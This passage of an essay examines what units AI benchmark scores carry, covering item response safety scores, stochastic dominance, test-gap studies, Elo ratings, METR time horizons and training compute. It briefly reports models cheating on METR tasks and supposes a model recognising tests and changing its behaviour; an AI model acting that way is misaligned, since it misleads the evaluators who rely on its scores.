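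Units of latent safety can diverge widely from percentage points of safe responses. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate item response model with unequal slopes to each of six safety benchmarks. On Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 attempts by people to provoke harmful responses, 67 of 77 models responded safely more than 95% of the time. Yet models with safe-response rates of 95.7% and 99.9% were almost five units apart in latent safety.

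Spagliardi and colleagues see this as a finer ranking of the safest models. The ranking may be useful, but the size of the gap could easily change. The two rates correspond to 43 harmful responses and one. If the judge had marked one more of the safer model's responses as harmful, the log-odds of a safe response would have dropped by 0.69, about as much as when the rate of harmful responses rises from 0.5% to 1%. The gap also depends on the logistic curve near its ceiling, where link functions differ most. Spagliardi and colleagues also caution that safety might not be a single trait, since a model can resist direct requests and still be vulnerable to hidden instructions.

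Neither unit measures expected harm. To calculate that, we would multiply how often people make each kind of request by how likely the model is to respond harmfully and how much damage the response would do, then add up the results. Suppose one model gives ten harmful responses to 1,000 prompts, all of them insults, and another gives five, all of them usable instructions for making a nerve agent. The second model has half the rate of harmful responses but is far more dangerous. Benchmark designers also tend to choose prompts for difficulty or breadth of topics, so the mix is a poor guide to how often people make each kind of request.

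All these scores depend on a model behaving the same way in tests as outside them. If it can recognise a test and change its behaviour, its responses no longer show how much of the trait it has in ordinary use.

### Which comparisons safety scores support

If the same judge scores two models on the same prompts under the same conditions, we can say which one responds harmfully less often to prompts of that kind, and by what ratio or how many percentage points, within sampling error. We can compare changes over time in the same way if the prompts and the judge stay the same and developers have not trained on the prompts.

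An item response score for one behaviour can support a ranking of models if a single ability explains the answers well. None of these studies tested whether equal differences in this score represent equal differences in safety, so there is no support yet for a claim that one model's lead in latent safety is twice another's. Whether one model is safer overall depends on the choice of behaviours, weights and units, unless that model does better on every behaviour that matters for the decision.

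## Comparisons that need no assumed unit

There are two ways to compare AI models without assuming that the points on a scale are equal in size. One is to keep only the conclusions that hold under every order-preserving transformation of the scores. The other is to use a unit from outside the test, such as the odds of winning a contest or the time people need for a task.

### When a higher average is safe

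Suppose a test places AI models at levels from 0 to 3, but we don't know how large the steps between levels are. Three families have four models each.

| Family | Levels of its models | Share reaching level 1 | Share reaching level 2 | Share reaching level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1, 2, 3, 3 | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| G | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| H | 0, 3, 3, 3 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Let d₁, d₂ and d₃ be the unknown sizes of the three steps. A family's average is the sum of the steps, each multiplied by the share of models that climb it. F's average minus G's is therefore

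0.25d₁ + 0.25d₂ + 0.25d₃

which is positive for any step sizes. F's average minus H's is

0.25d₁ − 0.25d₃

so F leads if the first step is larger than the last, and H leads if it is smaller.

A larger share of F's models than of G's reaches every level. Statisticians call this *first-order stochastic dominance*, and it guarantees that F has the higher average on every order-preserving scale. The distributions of F and H cross, so we can give either family the higher average by stretching the part of the scale where it does better. The distributions of the two laboratories in the earlier example, with scores of 1, 4 and 16 and of 5, 6 and 7, also cross, which is why taking square roots reversed the order of their averages.

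### A gap that grows or shrinks with the scale

Dominance shows which average is higher, but not how large the gap is or whether it has grown. In *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3*, Bond and Lang (2013) examined how much conclusions about a gap's size and growth depend on the scale. Influential earlier studies had found that black and white American children started school with similar reading scores and that the gap then widened sharply.

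Bond and Lang begin with four imaginary pupils and four levels of skill, a to d. Two black pupils are at levels a and c, and two white pupils are at b and c. A year later every pupil has moved up one level. If the levels are equally spaced, the gap between the group averages has not changed. If b and c are almost the same, the gap has fallen from 1.15 standard deviations to zero. If a and b are almost the same, and so are c and d, the gap has risen from zero to 1.15 standard deviations.

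They then searched for order-preserving transformations of the scores on two real reading tests that would make the growth of the gap as small or as large as possible. One test came from the Early Childhood Longitudinal Study (ECLS-K), with about 11,400 children, and the other was the Peabody Individual Achievement Test (PIAT), with about 2,800 scores in each grade. The table gives the white average minus the black average, in standard deviations.

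| Scale | ECLS-K, start of kindergarten | ECLS-K, third grade | PIAT, kindergarten | PIAT, third grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Least growth | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Most growth | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| Best prediction of one test from another | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

White pupils have the higher average on every scale, although the lead of 0.06 is too small to distinguish from zero. The growth of the gap depends much more on the scale. On the PIAT, order-preserving changes to the scale can turn a gap that more than doubles into one that almost disappears.

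The second and third rows are deliberate extremes. On the PIAT, they come from scales that are close to step functions, with long stretches where extra points add almost nothing to the scaled score. Bond and Lang reply that such a scale would make sense if young children differed mainly in a few abilities, such as recognising letters or words. The extremes show how much the results can vary when only the order of scores is fixed, not which results are likely. The last row uses a less arbitrary criterion, and the two tests still give different answers about whether the gap grew.

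A publisher of a capability index could do the same with its slope ratio, but it would have to limit how uneven the alternative scales can be. If the scales only have to preserve the order of scores, the ratio can take any value.

### Gap measures that use only order

Another option is to replace the difference in averages with a measure that no relabelling can change. Ho and Reardon (2012), in *Estimating Achievement Gaps From Test Scores Reported in Ordinal "Proficiency" Categories*, start from the probability P that a random member of one group outscores a random member of the other. They convert it into

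V = √2 × Φ⁻¹(P)

where Φ⁻¹ gives the point on a standard normal distribution below which a share P of the distribution lies. If P is 50%, V is 0, and if P is 76%, V is about 1. When some order-preserving transformation would make both groups' scores normally distributed, V equals the difference between their averages on that scale, in standard deviations. We don't need to find the transformation, because P is the same on every scale.

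Pass rates also use only order, but gaps between them can mislead. Ho and Reardon give the example of fourth-grade reading scores in Alabama. Between 2005 and 2007, the gap between the shares of white and black pupils who reached the "Basic" level narrowed by 5.5 percentage points, while the gaps at the "Proficient" and "Advanced" levels widened by 1.5 and 1.3 points. When both groups improve, more white pupils may cross a high threshold because more of them were already close to it, so the wider gaps need not mean that the best black pupils fell further behind. Two AI families that improve equally could likewise appear to converge on an easy benchmark and diverge on a hard one.

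V avoids this problem, but a constant V does not mean the gap in ability is constant. In the four-pupil example, a random white pupil outscores a random black pupil with a probability of 62.5% in both years, counting ties as half. V is therefore the same in both years, although the gap may have grown or shrunk.

### Two model families

We can apply both methods to the scores that Epoch AI gives three successive models from each of two companies.

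| Company | Oldest | Middle | Newest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 125.8 | 128.3 | 150.0 |
| Anthropic | 119.2 | 126.6 | 149.9 |

OpenAI's model is ahead in every column, so OpenAI's average is higher on every order-preserving scale. An OpenAI model also outscores an Anthropic model in six of the nine possible pairs, which gives P = 67% and V = 0.61.

The conclusion is fragile because it holds only if OpenAI is ahead in every column, and its lead in the last one is only 0.1 points. If Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 150.1, the distributions would have crossed, P would have fallen to 56%, and a scale that stretched the top enough would have put Anthropic's average ahead. Dominance doesn't depend on the scale, but it still depends on noisy data, and the early scores also have wide margins of error.

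The result also depends on which models are compared. A company that releases several small, cheap models lowers its score distribution without becoming less capable. Analysts can reduce this problem by comparing models of similar price, or only the best model each company has on a given date.

Companies' best models can also be compared by how many months apart they reach the same score. If one company first reaches a certain score in January and another in July, the second is six months behind at that level. If the delay at a higher level is three months, it has halved. Both results hold on every scale that preserves the order of the scores. The difference in capability may still have grown, because the leader may now improve more in three months than it used to in six.

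### The odds of winning

Contests provide a unit of a different kind. In the Bradley–Terry model, each player has a strength s, and

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

If players A and B have strengths s_A and s_B, the odds that A beats B are s_A / s_B, so doubling a player's strength doubles its odds against every opponent. This is the division form of the Rasch model, with an opponent in place of a test item. Elo ratings put strength on a logarithmic scale, where a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of winning by 10 and a 100-point lead gives a 64% chance of winning.

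This unit leads to testable predictions. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1, and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A should beat C at 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. If A actually wins only 70% of its games against C, no set of strengths fits all three results.

Even a perfect fit gives a unit that applies only to that form of contest. Suppose one player beats another in 60% of single games, a lead of 70 Elo points. In matches won by the first player to take four games, the same player wins 71% of the time, a lead of 156 points. A player who wins 90% of single games leads by 382 points in single games and 1,025 in matches. The first lead grows 2.2-fold and the second 2.7-fold, so even the relative sizes of the leads depend on the format.

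Some AI leaderboards calculate such ratings from visitors' votes on which of two anonymous answers is better. The unit then depends on the voters as well. If casual users prefer model A to model B 80% of the time and programmers are evenly divided, A leads by 241 points among casual users, while the models tie among programmers. If equal numbers of each group vote, A wins 65% of the votes and leads by 108 points.

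In a game such as chess, winning is close to what we mean by playing well. An AI model can win votes without being more capable, because people may vote for an answer that is friendly, long or confidently wrong.

### Human working time

METR's time horizon uses the clock. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Where nobody has a usable time, it relies on estimates. It then runs each AI model several times on every task. As METR (2026) explains, it fits a separate curve for each model:

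P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here σ is the logistic curve, t is the time a human takes to do the task, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the fitted chance of success is 50%. The task length at which it is 80% is h × (1/4)^(1/β). With h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, for example, that is about 1.2 hours.

In an ordinary item response model, the analyst infers each item's difficulty from the test-takers' answers, but METR measures it separately, as the number of minutes the task takes people. The horizon therefore has a true zero, and "twice the horizon" means that the model reaches 50% on tasks that take people twice as long.

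A model's chance of success can still vary widely among tasks of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Human time is thus only a rough guide to how hard a task is for AI. Fithian reached a similar conclusion with 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, finding that difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time.

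#### How reliable the current numbers are

The tasks are almost too short to measure the best models. The suite that METR used in early 2026 had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

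Near the limit, the choice of curve also matters. METR tried a range of reasonable alternatives for Opus 4.6, and the resulting horizons varied by a factor of about 1.5. With the logistic curve, extra successes can even lower the horizon. If METR counted every attempt by Opus 4.6 at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, its horizon would fall from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve would become steeper and reach 50% at a shorter task length.

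How evaluators treat cheating can matter far more. METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on this choice. R&D World reported a horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not regard any of the three as a robust measurement.

In November 2026, METR updated its evaluations, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Some of the new tasks are longer and more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require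 judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

The growth rate is more robust than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tested. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, all the horizons are too, so their ratios, and so the doubling time, stay the same. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. This could happen if METR's stronger workers took on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

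#### Minutes or logarithms

According to Cotra, the horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. This alone doesn't show whether capability itself grew exponentially. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If capability is proportional to minutes, the 426-minute gain between these versions is more than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the same gain is only 1.3 doublings.

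Critics who find the first reading absurd trace the exponential growth to people rather than AI. They argue that the time a person needs grows exponentially with the difficulty of the task relative to the person's ability:

time = 10^(difficulty − ability)

On this view, an AI model that gains the same amount of ability every year will double its time horizon at regular intervals. When people are tested, their completion times tend to be roughly lognormal, meaning that the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, and more able people tend to be faster by a constant factor. On maintenance tasks from METR's own code, METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as its contractors.

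The evidence supports part of this argument. If differences between people multiply completion times, the logarithm of time is the sum of a task term and a person term, which is the structure that conjoint measurement requires. Researchers can test this by checking whether someone who takes twice as long as a colleague on one task also takes twice as long on every other task. But the same times fit a model in which time is difficulty divided by ability, just as the same answers fit both forms of the Rasch model. The data therefore justify using the logarithm of time as much as using minutes, but they don't show that equal ratios of time correspond to equal differences in ability.

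Whether to use minutes or their logarithm may depend on the question. Minutes are a natural unit for asking how long a task a model could take over from a person, and logarithms are natural for asking how many times that length must double to reach month-long tasks.

Neither unit shows how performance on METR's tasks relates to capability in general. METR stresses that its tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and that people attempt them without the background knowledge an experienced employee would have. It found similar exponential trends in other domains, though the horizons themselves differed, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. An eight-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model can do a professional's daily work.

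### Prediction loss and training computation

Language models learn by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word. *Prediction loss* is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of zero would mean the model predicted every token with certainty. Lowering the loss by 0.1 raises the typical probability (the geometric mean of p) by about 10.5%, whether the loss starts at 3 or at 2. Loss therefore has a definite unit for a fixed text and a fixed way of dividing it into tokens.

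Equal reductions in loss need not be equally useful. Suppose 1% of the tokens in a text are the decisive steps of mathematical arguments. A model that raises its probability for each of these tokens from 10% to 90% reduces its average loss by 0.01 × ln 9 = 0.022. Another model could achieve the same reduction by multiplying its probability for every token by about 1.022. The first improvement might make the model much better at mathematics, while users might never notice the second.

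Computation has an even clearer unit, because engineers can count the arithmetic operations used in training. Over wide ranges, the part of the loss that training can remove falls roughly as a power of the computation, not linearly. If each tenfold increase in computation removes 11% of what remains, four models trained with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units have removable losses of 1.00, 0.89, 0.79 and 0.70.

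| Measure | First gap | Second gap | Third gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units of computation | 9 | 90 | 900 |
| Logarithm of computation (base 10) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Removable loss | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Progress across the same four models speeds up, stays steady or slows down depending on which of the three measures is used, and all three have sound units. No one has proved which measure, if any, is proportional to capability.

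Computation is also an input, and developers keep finding ways to get more from it. They can express such an improvement as *effective compute*, the amount of computation an older method would need to match the new model. If a new method using 100 units of computation gets the same benchmark score as the old one using 400, it is four times as efficient on that benchmark. This comparison uses the scores only to tell whether two models perform equally well, so no order-preserving transformation of the scores can change the result. Another benchmark may give a different multiple, especially if the new method includes training on tasks like those in the first benchmark.

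### Units taken from an outcome

An analyst can also use data to convert capability scores into an outcome people care about. Suppose an employer tries three AI models with index scores of 100, 110 and 120, and they save each employee an average of 1, 4 and 5 hours a week. The first ten-point increase saves three more hours, and the second saves one more. Squaring the index scores would not change the hours saved, so this comparison does not assume that the points are equal. Fitting a straight line to the results would reintroduce that assumption.

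Bond and Lang (2018), in *The Black–White Education Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K-7*, replaced each school test score in each grade with the average amount of education that children with that score eventually completed. After correcting for measurement error, they found no racial component in how the gap changed over the first eight years of school. They argue that the growing gap in earlier studies probably reflected excessive measurement error in early-grade tests.

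The result concerns expected education, and another outcome could change the relative sizes of the gaps between the same pupils. A single outcome may also have more than one natural unit. If three scores predict wages of $20,000, $30,000 and $45,000, the second gap is 1.5 times the first in dollars, but the two gaps are equal in log wages. Bond and Lang describe the choice between wages and log wages as essentially a judgement about welfare.

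Epoch's conversion of its index into time horizons is a regression of this kind, with human working time as the outcome. For AI, the relation may also change as people learn to use the models, so that a model scoring 120 saves more hours next year than it does now. The effect of a model with a record score is harder to predict, because nobody has observed outcomes at that score. The prediction depends on how the analyst extends the curve, and several extensions may fit the data from lower-scoring models equally well.
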